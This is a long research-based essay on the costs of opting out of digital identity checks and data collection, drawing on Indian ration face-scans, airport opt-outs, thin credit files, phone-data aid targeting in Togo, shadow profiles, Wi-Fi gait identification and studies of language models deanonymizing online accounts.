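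The ministry says that 52.68 percent received rations through face matching in December, but its counts, 27.9 million out of 47.3 million, work out to 59 percent. Depending on which figure is right, either 47 or 41 percent received no rations through face matching that month.

The counts show that 19.4 million people had no face-matched ration that month, but they don't show that the scan stopped them. Only 2.2 million of them had failed to complete the earlier steps. Rizwan describes the 45.1 million as still awaiting face matching, whereas the ministry says they had finished it. If the ministry is right, incomplete enrollment explains about one in nine of these cases. Failed scans on collection day could explain some of the rest. Other people may have stayed home that month, or received food that the worker didn't record through the scanner.

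Many centers also had no food to give. Rizwan reports that some in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months, but women still had to come in for scans to stay on the list. The wider nutrition program, which includes cooked meals for children, failed to reach many people even before face scans were introduced. The number of children getting food at the centers fell from 82.9 million to 67.5 million between 2016 and 2021, according to an extract in Scroll from Ramani Atkuri's book *Staying Alive*. Enrollment in face matching has not closed the gap. In May 2026 the program had 89.3 million registered beneficiaries, of whom 51.7 million received food for at least 21 days, according to IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026).

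The evidence does not support the claim that failed scans denied food to half of those eligible. Well-documented cases show that some women lost food after their scans failed to match, but nobody has published a credible count of them. Rizwan guessed more than a million by assuming that one center in ten has the same losses as a single center in Bihar, where a worker had removed eight women.

The high match rate is also an unreliable measure of how many people got fed. Between December and June, the number of matched people fell from 45.1 million to about 42.8 million. The rate rose only because the number of eligible people fell faster, from 47.3 million to 43.7 million. Some of that drop reflects children growing too old for the rations, and the ministry may have changed how it counts, since the June figure covers "active" beneficiaries. But workers also told Rizwan that supervisors had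 ordered them to delete women who kept failing and add others who could pass. If two of a center's 20 women fail, deleting them raises its match rate from 90 to 100 percent without the app recognizing anyone new.

Kishwar and Goyal, two legal scholars, point out in *Automating Exclusion* (2026) that Indian law gives pregnant women, nursing mothers and children a right to the food handed out after a face scan. Sending an eligible woman away with nothing because her scan failed is therefore an exclusion error, even if the app correctly records that her face did not match. Kishwar and Goyal want the government to publish refusal rates and the outcomes of disputes.

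### Refusing a face scan at the airport

US airports are a better place to look for people who refuse deliberately, because the official rule gives them a full alternative. TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology* states that a traveler who declines a face scan will get a manual ID check and will not wait longer or lose her place in line.

*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) collected reports from hundreds of travelers at 91 airports about trips between March 2024 and June 2025. Ninety-nine percent said no officer had told them aloud that they could opt out of facial recognition, and some described hostile treatment when they tried. *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, reports that 51 percent of those surveyed were unable or too uncomfortable to refuse. These people still got through security normally.

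The survey can't show how often any of this happens to ordinary passengers. The Algorithmic Justice League ran it while campaigning against the scans, and people found the questionnaire through the group's website, newsletters and social media. Travelers with a bad experience had more reason to fill it in. Official complaints, on the other hand, probably undercount the problem. A US government privacy board found only 97 complaints that mentioned face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, but TSA's complaint system had no category for the subject.

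Techdirt's *TSA's Opt-In Facial Recognition Program Doesn't Seem All That Optional* quotes a traveler whose refusal confused the officer at the desk. The officer asked a colleague which manager to call, and the colleague told her to compare the traveler's face with the passport photo. The officer then said, "You're my first opt out." The traveler got her manual check, but the colleague also said that someone had to enter her reason for refusing on the screen, which would leave a record that some people who refuse may also object to.

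Signs can also make refusal harder. The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* describes legal scholar Redmon's argument that the right to decline often exists only in theory. Some signs refer to face recognition only as "biometric identity technology." The right also depends on TSA policy, which the agency opposed writing into law, according to *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*, an article republished by Senator Merkley's office.

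AARP explains that US citizens may refuse the US border agency's face scan, but most foreigners may not. The European Union's new entry system requires face scans and fingerprints from all visitors from outside the bloc and generally keeps the data for at least three years. An American who objects to the EU scan would have to give up visiting Paris, for example, to avoid it.

The evidence suggests that people who keep refusing a digital check for a domestic flight usually get a manual one, sometimes after an argument. Nobody seems to have measured how much longer the manual check takes, or how many people give in at the desk.

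### Age checks, identity numbers, interviews and clinics

Since July 2025, British law has required websites that carry pornography to check that visitors are adults. Accepted methods include a face scan that estimates age, a credit card check and photo ID. Sites treat an adult who refuses every method as they would a child. Some block her entirely, while others offer a reduced service. When the rules took effect, the social network Bluesky blocked adult material and switched off direct messages for British users who had not proved their age. It is hard to know how many adults refuse. Some avoid the check by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country.

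In 2018, India's Supreme Court allowed governments to require Aadhaar, the national digital identity, for welfare programs. Someone who objected to getting an Aadhaar number could lose her subsidized grain. In Jharkhand, however, a ration card needed only one linked household member, so a husband with a number could collect grain for a wife without one. The rules and their effects on unlinked households are well documented, but the number of those households that objected to Aadhaar is not.

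In a large experiment on job interviews, reported in 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 percent chose the AI, and the rest got a human interview. Applicants with higher test scores were more likely to choose a human, so refusing the AI was if anything a mildly good sign at the firm studied. If an employer offers only an AI interview, an applicant who refuses it may have to withdraw, and the employer's records may not distinguish her from someone who lost interest in the job.

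Many doctors now use software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Patients who refuse it should lose little, because the doctor can still examine them and type the notes afterward. They might get less eye contact or a more hurried appointment, and some patients may agree to the software because they don't want to annoy their doctor. There seems to be little evidence on either point, and no good comparison of the care received by patients who refuse and those who agree.

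### From failing a check to refusing one

If a ration shop's machine shows no linked name, the dealer cannot serve the customer, whatever the reason. In that respect, the Jharkhand results apply directly to people who refuse to link. They probably understate what a firm refuser, who would never link, would lose, because many of the unlinked households soon linked. In the early areas, 23.5 percent of cards had no linked number in May 2016, but only 5.5 percent by October. If all the extra losses fell on the quarter or so of these households that remained unlinked, their chance of getting nothing rose by about 40 percentage points, rather than 10. This is a rough estimate, since households that linked late may also have missed some rations.

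On the other hand, someone who refuses can usually enroll later if the loss becomes too painful, whereas the woman in Bihar with the outdated photo had tried twice and could not. A refuser with money can also buy rice elsewhere. The people who failed the check in Jharkhand were poorer than their neighbors, so losing the ration probably harmed them more than it would harm a well-off refuser.

Better cameras, offline matching and help with updating old photos would get food to more of the women who fail the scan, but would not help a woman who objects to it. These fixes may also weaken the case for keeping a manual route, because fewer people would go unmatched. Staff may also treat women who refuse differently from women who fail. Shyamla Devi bent the rules for children whose mothers had tried and failed, but it is unclear whether she would do the same for a mother who refused to face the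 camera. The experiments by John and her colleagues suggest that people who refuse get less sympathy.

Official figures may not distinguish people who refuse a digital check from people who fail one. In September 2025 the Poshan Tracker's public dashboard listed five million beneficiaries as having "opted out", though many of them may have wanted the food. According to Scroll's extract, nobody could tell whether they had refused it or been unable to register.

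## How models judge people they have little data about

Someone who passes every identity check may still have a thin file, and a model usually fills the gaps with data about similar people. The thinner the file, the more weight the model gives that data. This can hurt a reliable borrower or help an unreliable one. Lerman expected people like his Camden man to fare badly. Researchers have since measured how people with little data fare in American mortgage lending and in an emergency aid program in Togo.

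### Two loans or forty

In an invented example, a lender accepts applicants whom it expects to make at least 90 percent of their payments on time. One applicant has made 98 percent of hers on time. The people in her group, who might be her neighbors or people with similar jobs, average 85 percent. The lender combines the two figures:

estimate = w × (her own rate) + (1 − w) × (group rate), where w = n / (n + k)

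Here n is the number of entries in her file, such as loans and credit cards, and k is the number of entries at which her own record counts for as much as the group's. The lender uses k = 8. With two entries, her own record gets a weight of 2/10. The estimate is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 85, or about 88 percent, and the lender refuses her. If she had forty entries and had paid just as reliably, the weight would be 40/48, the estimate would be about 96 percent, and she would get the loan. Statisticians call this pull toward the group average shrinkage.

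The same formula helps a risky applicant whose group has a good record, such as one who has made only 75 percent of his payments on time in a group that averages 95 percent.

| Entries in the file | Weight on own record | Her estimate (own rate 98%, group 85%) | His estimate (own rate 75%, group 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 88%, refused | 91%, accepted |
| 5 | 38% | 90%, accepted | 87%, refused |
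| 40 | 83% | 96%, accepted | 78%, refused |

There is a good reason for the pull. Two loans can go well by luck, and in a group that averages 85 percent, most people with two excellent entries will turn out to be less reliable than they look so far. The best value of k depends on how noisy a single entry is and how much people in the group really differ:

k = (variance of one entry around a person's true rate) / (variance of true rates within the group)

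If true rates in the group have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the result of a single loan varies around the borrower's true rate with a standard deviation of about 14, k is roughly 200/25, or 8. When the members of a group are more alike, k is larger and an unusual member needs a longer record to stand out. This weighting minimizes the average squared error across the whole group, but it underestimates the reliability of the woman with two loans, who really is as reliable as her record suggests.

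The decision also depends heavily on which comparison group the lender chooses. A Manhattan professional might have only two entries because she cut up her credit cards years ago. If the lender compares her with her neighbors, who average 95 percent, a 98 percent record gives her an estimate of about 96 percent and she gets the loan. If it compares her with other people who have thin files, and they average 85 percent, it refuses her.

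### How many Americans have no credit record

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 26 million American adults had been "credit invisible" in 2010, meaning that they had no record at a national credit bureau. This was the usual figure for ten years, until *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) reduced the 2010 estimate to 13.5 million. By 2020 the number of credit invisible adults had fallen to 7 million, or 2.7 percent of adults.

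The mistake occurred because the regulator's sample of credit records left out anyone whose file held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so these people looked as if they had no file. The first report also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by counting people as having a record even if the file showed only that a lender had once looked them up.

Many more people have records with too little information or no recent activity, so a standard model cannot score them.

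| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without recent activity, no score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record too thin to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

In 2020 the two unscored groups totaled about 25 million people. The distinction between the groups matters for anyone who opts out, because a person who stops borrowing doesn't become credit invisible right away. Her old accounts stay on file for years while her record goes stale. It is impossible to tell from these counts how many people became unscored on purpose.

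A person whom one model cannot score may still get a number from another company's model, since each company sets its own minimum.

### Noisy scores and mortgages

Even people who have a credit score may have an imprecise one. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the anonymous credit files of 50 million Americans to see how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Because lenders never learn whether the people they reject would have repaid, Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants, including rejected ones, later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans or credit cards.

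The study measured accuracy mainly by how often a score ranks a borrower who repays above one who defaults. Random guessing would rank them correctly half the time. By this measure, the score was 7 percent less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The gap may exist because the scoring model was built around the majority. US law forbids lenders from using race in such models, which might stop a model from learning that the same facts mean different things in different groups. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 facts in each credit file. They trained separate models for each group, and in another test gave the smaller group more weight. Neither change noticeably narrowed the gap.

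The contents of the files explained more of the accuracy gap. For people with one or two accounts, the score ranked a repayer above a defaulter 72 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage. Together, thin files, past defaults and a narrow mix of accounts explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspect that a first default is harder to predict for people with less stable incomes, but their evidence is only suggestive.

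To find out how this affects applicants, they simulated a lender that uses a more general version of the shrinkage formula, which gives less weight to noisier information. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. In the invented example, increasing the noise of each entry by the same factor would multiply k by nearly five.

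In the simulation, lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and over 50 percent of others. Making the scores equally precise for both groups raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from people whom lenders had wrongly rejected.

Approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because with better scores lenders also turned down people they had been approving by mistake, like the man with the 75 percent record. The claim that more data would halve the gap is therefore roughly right only for minority applicants.

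The simulation also gives some support for looking beyond the credit score. When Blattner and Nelson removed all the other information a lender might have, such as an applicant's debts relative to her income, the gap in wrongful rejections grew. Having an underwriter read applicants' documents may therefore help people with thin credit files the most.

Thin credit files also tend to stay thin, because someone who cannot get a mortgage has no way to show that she would have repaid it. Blattner suggests in Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) that banks lend to some people with low scores "and see who pays". She says some financial technology companies already do this.

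### Rent and bank records

Lenders could also fill a thin file with records that credit bureaus don't usually hold, but not all such records help. Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, which many poorer borrowers use and ordinary credit files leave out, but this did not narrow the accuracy gap at all.

Bank and rent records look more promising. In 2019 FinRegLab, a research nonprofit, examined data from six lenders and found that records of money moving through bank accounts predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores, and that the two together predicted it better. In 2021 Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, began looking for regular rent payments in applicants' bank statements. It reported that 17 percent of a sample of applicants its software had not approved, none of whom had recently owned a home, could have qualified if the software had counted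 their rent. Fannie Mae promised that missed rent payments would not count against anyone.

These records help a person who has never had a credit card but will let a lender read her bank statements. They could make things worse for someone who refuses, through the same process that raised the price for untracked drivers. In the invented example, suppose the most reliable people with thin files all share their bank records, and the average for those who don't falls from 85 to 80 percent. The woman with two loans now gets an estimate of 84 percent instead of 88, and she needs ten entries instead of five to reach the cutoff.

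### Cash aid by phone in Togo

When Covid reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor people, and the last census had not asked about wealth. The government's emergency program, Novissi, first sent cash to informal workers around the capital. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, but could pay only 29 percent of the people who registered in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, or small districts.

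Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped design and test a way to choose who would receive cash aid, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Satellite images showed which cantons were poorest. The researchers then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their living conditions and matched the answers to their phone records, including when and where they made calls and how they moved money. Software learned which patterns went with poverty and used them to estimate how poor other subscribers were. Those estimated to be poorest qualified for the cash.

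In a test on 8,915 subscribers, this method missed 53 percent of the people in the poorest 29 percent. Choosing people at random would have missed about 70 percent, and the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59 and 78 percent. The program's original rule of paying informal workers was the worst of these. A detailed household survey would probably have done better than phone data. In a simulated national program, phone data missed half of the poorest people, while a score based on such a survey missed 37 percent. However, Togo had no such survey of its whole population.

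Novissi took registrations and made payments only by phone, so people without access to a phone got nothing. Several people could share one if each had a SIM card. In 2018 and 2019, half of rural adults owned a phone, with ownership at 71 percent among men but only 33 percent among women. The people left out were also poorer. Households that gave surveyors no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

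The 53 percent figure covers only phone subscribers, so it understates the share of poor people the method would miss. If only half of the poorest adults had phones and the software identified 47 percent of them, it would find fewer than one in four of the poorest adults. The true figure is uncertain because phone ownership had probably risen by 2020 and some people could borrow a phone.

The software could not score some people with phones because their SIM cards had not made a call or sent a text in the months before registration. These cards accounted for 27 percent of registrations. Aiken and colleagues think some people bought a new card just to apply. Many eligible people never tried to register, and those who did needed four attempts on average.

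A fairness check found that the software did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But the check covered only people with phone records, so it could not detect the disadvantage faced by rural women without phones.

Having little data on record can also work in a person's favor. The researchers tested a simpler rule that gave priority to people who spent the least on calls and texts. Under that rule, a shopkeeper who hardly used her phone because she disliked being tracked would have looked poor and might have received the money. The rule missed 68 percent of the poorest subscribers, barely better than chance, and the researchers warned that people could learn to manipulate it.

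### Does phone data work elsewhere?

In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues found that phone records identified the poorest households in an Afghan aid program nearly as accurately as surveys did. But *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that this kind of targeting may miss the most marginalized people where few of them own phones.

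*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared wealth predicted from phone data with people's actual wealth in four countries, and its results are less encouraging. The correlation was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in wealth that phone data accounted for, which was roughly 35 percent in Togo and 4 percent in Afghanistan. Predictions of who was short of food were poor in all four countries, and predictions of income were close to useless.

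The Afghan sample came from the villages of a single province, where people differ less from one another. The predictions for Togo and Côte d'Ivoire also got worse when the researchers looked only at villages or only at cities. A good part of the software's success therefore came from telling richer areas from poorer ones, and it was less good at telling richer people from poorer ones within the same village. The study covered only phone subscribers, and the researchers warn that leaving out everyone else could make programs for the rural poor less efficient.

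A government with little money has to consider cost as well as accuracy. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) used data from Bangladesh and Togo to compare three ways of identifying poor households: using phone data, surveying households, and asking communities who was poor. Surveys of a household's circumstances were the most accurate, but phone data was more cost-effective when a program had a small budget and many households to screen. The researchers estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' aid programs. A cheap method can leave more money for the payments themselves, but people without phones will get none of it if the payments are digital too.

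### Patients missing from medical data

In health data poverty, patients lose out because the data includes too few people like them. The problem starts with where developers get their records. In 2020 Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz examined 56 studies that trained diagnostic software on data from patients in identifiable parts of the United States. Forty used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and none used patients from 34 other states.

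Models are less accurate for people they have little data about. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three programs that look for skin cancer on 656 photographs with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The programs did worse on dark skin than light skin, and further training on the new photographs closed the gap. In a more controlled test in 2020, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained the same chest X-ray software on collections with different shares of men and women. The software was less accurate for whichever sex was underrepresented.

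Giving the smaller group more weight did not help Blattner and Nelson's credit models, because the models lacked information about each applicant. The skin programs had a full photograph of each patient but lacked examples of other people with similar skin. Collecting more photographs of dark-skinned patients can fix that, but more credit files from other people will not help a lender much in judging a woman with two loans.

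Software that reads medical records can have the same problem as credit models, because a blank in a record may mean several things. In 2018, Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber studied laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did. A model trained on such records may learn to treat a missing test as a sign that no doctor was worried. If a patient refused the test, the model could overestimate her health.

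Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a related error in 2019, in software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by their expected medical costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so they had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Someone who avoids doctors by choice might be passed over for the same reason, though neither study looked at people who had refused care.

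### People who don't use chatbots

Chatbot developers rely heavily on conversations and ratings from people who already use chatbots. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention to Non-Adopters* that this leaves out the needs of everyone else. They cite a June 2025 survey in which 66 percent of Americans had never used ChatGPT, a share that is probably smaller now. Among American online crowdworkers, who do much of the paid rating and labeling, only 5 percent had never used a chatbot.

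The researchers interviewed 23 non-adopters, people who rarely or never used chatbots, and surveyed 230 people online, 136 of whom were non-adopters. Many interviewees were not resisting chatbots. One had heard about ChatGPT from her younger sister, who promised to teach her but never did. In the survey, non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to list physical tasks among their three most important, and 60 percent more likely to include caring for others. One interviewee wanted help with the "huge nightmare" of scheduling groups that mixed students from two grades.

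The study shows that non-adopters have different priorities, but it did not measure whether chatbots are any worse at the tasks non-adopters care about. A chatbot trained on office workers' questions might still be good at arranging a school timetable. The survey was also online, so it probably missed the people least comfortable with computers.

Zhou and colleagues want developers to involve non-adopters when they collect ratings and design tests. The woman with the busy sister might be glad to take part, but someone who avoids chatbots to keep her data from the companies would presumably say no, so her needs would still be missing from the results.

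## Whether opting out keeps a person from being known

Someone who stays off social media, leaves her phone at home and pays cash stops supplying data about herself. Companies and governments can still learn about her from her friends, from people who resemble her, from sensors that detect her body, or from what she posts under another name. Barocas and Nissenbaum thought that inferences from similar people could be enough to make opting out nearly pointless. The evidence is stronger for some of these methods than for others, and much of it comes from tests that made people easier to identify than they would normally be.

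### What friends give away

Researchers use the term "shadow profile" for the facts a company could infer about someone who never supplied them. According to *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), the term came from a suspicion that Facebook was secretly collecting information and keeping it in a hidden profile behind each user's account.

A social network can also learn about people who have no account. When members upload their address books, the network can tell which non-members they know. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) showed that software could combine these contacts with the friendships between members to deduce a substantial share of the relationships between non-members.

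Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, also inferred personal traits, using public records of the defunct social network Friendster. He looked at earlier stages of the network's growth and treated people who had not yet joined as outsiders. He predicted their relationship status and sexual orientation from friends who were already members, then checked the predictions against the profiles they later created. The method relies on patterns in who befriends whom. For example, straight women were more likely to have male friends, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

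The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each increase strengthened the effect of the other. Suppose a woman outside the network has 40 friends, a quarter of whom are members, and half of those members upload their contacts. Five friends then connect her to the network. If membership among her friends doubles, that number rises to 10 without her doing anything, and if every member also uploads contacts, it rises to 20.

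Garcia told Science News that his results show companies could build such profiles, not that they do. He also studied only two traits, and both follow regular patterns among friends.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell concluded in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) that a platform could keep about 95 percent of its potential to predict what a person will write even after she deletes her account, as long as her friends stay. They collected almost 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most, then estimated how often an ideal program could guess a user's next word. With the user's own earlier posts, it could be right about 53 percent of the time, and the posts of eight or nine contacts alone worked about as well. With posts from an unlimited number of contacts, the estimate rose to 60.8 percent, which is 95 percent of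 the 64.0 percent they estimated for a program that also had the user's own posts.

However, much of any tweet is ordinary English or talk about the day's news, which strangers' posts can also help predict. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced a user's real contacts with unrelated accounts, the limit on prediction accuracy was still 51.2 percent. Real contacts raised it by 9.6 points, and the user's own posts added another 3.2. Contacts therefore supplied 75 percent of the personal information, measured as the gain over strangers' posts.

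These figures are also upper limits on how accurately a person's words could be guessed, and nobody built a profile from them. The researchers identified each person's contacts from the accounts she mentioned on Twitter. Someone who never joined has mentioned nobody there, so the company would have to find her friends some other way.

Friends can also hand over facts about a person directly, with no inference needed. About 270,000 people installed an app that passed their data, and their Facebook friends' data, to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* uses the structure of the network to estimate that this exposed 68 million US profiles, about 250 per installation. Facebook later counted 70.6 million. Refusing the app barely protected a Facebook user with hundreds of friends, but someone with no Facebook account had no profile to expose.

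### When someone similar sells her data

A company can also learn about someone who has opted out by using data about people she has never met, if they resemble her. In the model in *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), this lowers the price of personal data. Once someone similar has shared data that reveals most of her private information, she values keeping the rest private less, so she will sell it for less.

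Take two sisters, Ana and Ruth, and a company that wants to know their risk of an illness. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is from the model.) Either sister would give up $200 to stop the company from learning her risk exactly, and the company would gain $100 from learning it. The data are imperfect, so one sister's data remove only half of the company's uncertainty about her. If L is the share of the uncertainty about Ana that Ruth's data have already removed, the lowest price Ana will accept for her own data is

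price = $200 × (1 − L)² / (2 − L), where L = (correlation between the sisters' risks)² / 2

| Correlation between the sisters | Uncertainty about Ana that Ruth's data remove | Further uncertainty that Ana's data remove | Ana's lowest price if Ruth sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | $100 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 41% | $82 |
| 0.9 | 40.5% | 22% | $44 |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | $33 |

If the sisters' risks are unrelated, each wants $100 for data worth $50 to the company, so neither sells. If the risks have a correlation of 0.9, the company can offer each sister slightly more than $44. Both accept if each expects the other to. The company pays about $89 in total and gets information worth $125. Each sister loses $125 worth of privacy for $44, so she ends up $81 worse off.

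That outcome depends on what the sisters expect of each other. If Ana thinks Ruth will refuse, Ana again wants $100 and turns down the offer, and Ruth reasons the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can bring about whichever outcome suits it better. Two sisters could agree to refuse, but millions of strangers who resemble one another would find that much harder.

In the model, people may also value their privacy highly and still sell their data for almost nothing, because others have already revealed so much about them. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, a plain summary of the work, offers this as a reply to the common argument that people who give up their data so cheaply can't care much about privacy.

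Ana's refusal still limits what the company learns about her. The company removes 40.5 percent of its uncertainty about her if only Ruth sells, compared with 63 percent if Ana sells too.

### Choosing what to hide

A person could share harmless facts and hide only the ones that give her away. *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025) reports an experiment on how well people do this. In it, 970 people in the US answered six questions on subjects such as marriage, children, ice cream and nuclear power. They then chose which of their six answers to show an algorithm, while trying to keep it from guessing one of them. The algorithm had used 505 other people's answers to learn which answers tend to go together. Participants lost 20 pence for each answer they hid and up to £2 if the algorithm gave a high probability to the right answer.

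A married mother who wants to hide her marital status has reason to hide that she has children too, since most parents in the data were married. An unmarried mother with the same aim can reveal that she has children, because the algorithm will then probably guess that she is married. People with unusual combinations of traits can therefore mislead an algorithm by disclosing accurate information. This gives them some of the protection that Brunton and Nissenbaum sought through obfuscation, without any false data.

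Participants made the best choice in only 34 percent of rounds. In about one round in five, they showed the algorithm the very answer they were supposed to hide. Many did understand the link between marriage and children, but only 26 percent noticed that opinions on nuclear power were related to gender. (Men were more likely to be in favor.)

Telling participants that the algorithm used correlations made them do worse. They made the best choice in 31 percent of rounds, compared with 37 percent for those who weren't told, mainly because they began hiding answers that revealed nothing. More of them noticed the link between gender and nuclear power, but many hid their gender even when showing it would have misled the algorithm.

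Outwitting a real company would probably be harder, because it may have thousands of facts about a person and can infer things from what they withhold, while this algorithm ignored missing answers. Participants had little at stake, though, and never found out how well they had done, so people might improve with practice.

### Recognition by Wi-Fi

Cameras can record people who carry no device, and Wi-Fi may be able to recognize them too. A body disturbs radio waves as it moves through them. Wi-Fi devices regularly send the router unencrypted reports on how its signal is reaching them, so that it can aim the signal better. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested in *BFId* whether these reports contain enough information to tell who is walking past.

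The researchers recruited 197 people from a student panel, with an average age of 23, and got usable reports for 161 of them. Each person walked through the same space 40 times at a normal pace. After training on most of these walks, the software identified the walker in the rest with 99.5 percent accuracy. It still worked reliably when people hurried or carried a crate. When the researchers gave the software recordings of the empty room from just before people came in, it almost never matched them to the right person. This suggests that it was recognizing bodies rather than quirks of each recording session.

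The test was much easier than recognizing someone on the street. Participants could not wear skirts, heels or baggy clothes, and each session lasted no more than an hour, so the software never had to recognize anyone weeks later. It also only had to choose among people in its training data. Most people who pass a café that uses such software would not be in that data, and the study did not measure how often the software would mistake them for someone who was. When Todt and colleagues trained the software with a device in one position and tested it with a device in another, accuracy was below 5 percent in most cases and a little over 25 percent in the best case.

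Somebody would also need an earlier recording made when they knew who the person was. Todt and colleagues imagine protesters who usually carry their phones past a café but leave them at home on the day of a protest. On ordinary days, the phone identifies the person whose walk the router is recording. Someone who never carries a phone does not reveal her identity this way, although a nearby camera could still identify her.

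Turning off one's phone would not stop Wi-Fi sensing, because other people's devices nearby are enough, according to researchers quoted in Critical Comms' *Wi-Fi routers turned into surveillance devices*. One of them, Felix Morsbach, acknowledged that spies and criminals currently have easier ways to watch people, such as hacking security cameras or video doorbells. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes changing the reports that devices send to a router so that they hide people's movements but still help the router aim its signal. Equipment makers would have to adopt the change, since a passerby has no control over other people's Wi-Fi.

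### Matching anonymous accounts to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite earlier findings that ZIP code, birth date and gender are together enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. But until recently, linking an anonymous account to its owner usually took structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can do it from ordinary posts, for $1 to $4 per person in their first test.

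That test used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a model a description of each person and let it search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times. It gave no answer for most of the others.

In larger tests, the researchers could adjust the confidence level required for the software to name a match. The figures below are for settings at which 99 percent of its matches were correct.

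| What the software had to match | Number of candidates | Share of people it matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45% |
| Two halves of a Reddit user's history, a year apart | 10,000 | About a third |
| A Reddit user's film opinions in different forums | 9,781 | 2.8% |

An older method, without language models, matched 0.1 percent of the LinkedIn profiles.

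These success rates probably overstate how often people who are trying to hide would be identified. Someone who links her forum account to her LinkedIn page was not very worried about anonymity, and she may have mentioned her job or city more freely than a careful person would. Two halves of one account are also likely to be more alike than a person's public account and her secret one.

The closest thing to a realistic test used interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Researchers used an AI model to try to identify 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right but could not confirm this.

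In the larger tests, every person also had a matching account among the candidates, which an investigator could not count on. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, a simpler version of their software would still find about 9 percent of the people who had one, with 90 percent of its matches correct. Estimates for such rare matches are unstable, but they suggest that the method could still work when most of the people searched for have no matching account.

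People who have only partly opted out are most at risk of being identified from what they write online. A woman might leave Facebook to keep an illness private but discuss it on a patients' forum under a made-up name. If she also mentions her profession, her town and her dog's breed, a model may be able to work out who she is. A model can't identify someone this way if they write nothing online.

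### What other people's data cannot supply

Few people resemble each other as closely as Ana and her sister. Suppose instead that Ana lives in a large town where the correlation between any two people's risks is 0.3. *Too Much Data* gives formulas for how much the company learns about her in this case if she refuses to sell her data and others sell theirs.

| Townspeople who sell their data | Uncertainty about Ana that their data remove |
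|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 28% |
| An unlimited number | 30% |

After the first hundred sellers, the company learns almost nothing more about Ana from additional sellers. It has learned what the townspeople have in common, which removes 30 percent of its uncertainty about her. The other 70 percent is about how she differs from them, and only her own data, or something else specific to her, can reduce it. If she sold her data too, the share removed would rise to 59 percent. On these numbers, her refusal withholds about half of what the company could otherwise know about her. Refusal would withhold much less for a trait that similar people nearly always share.

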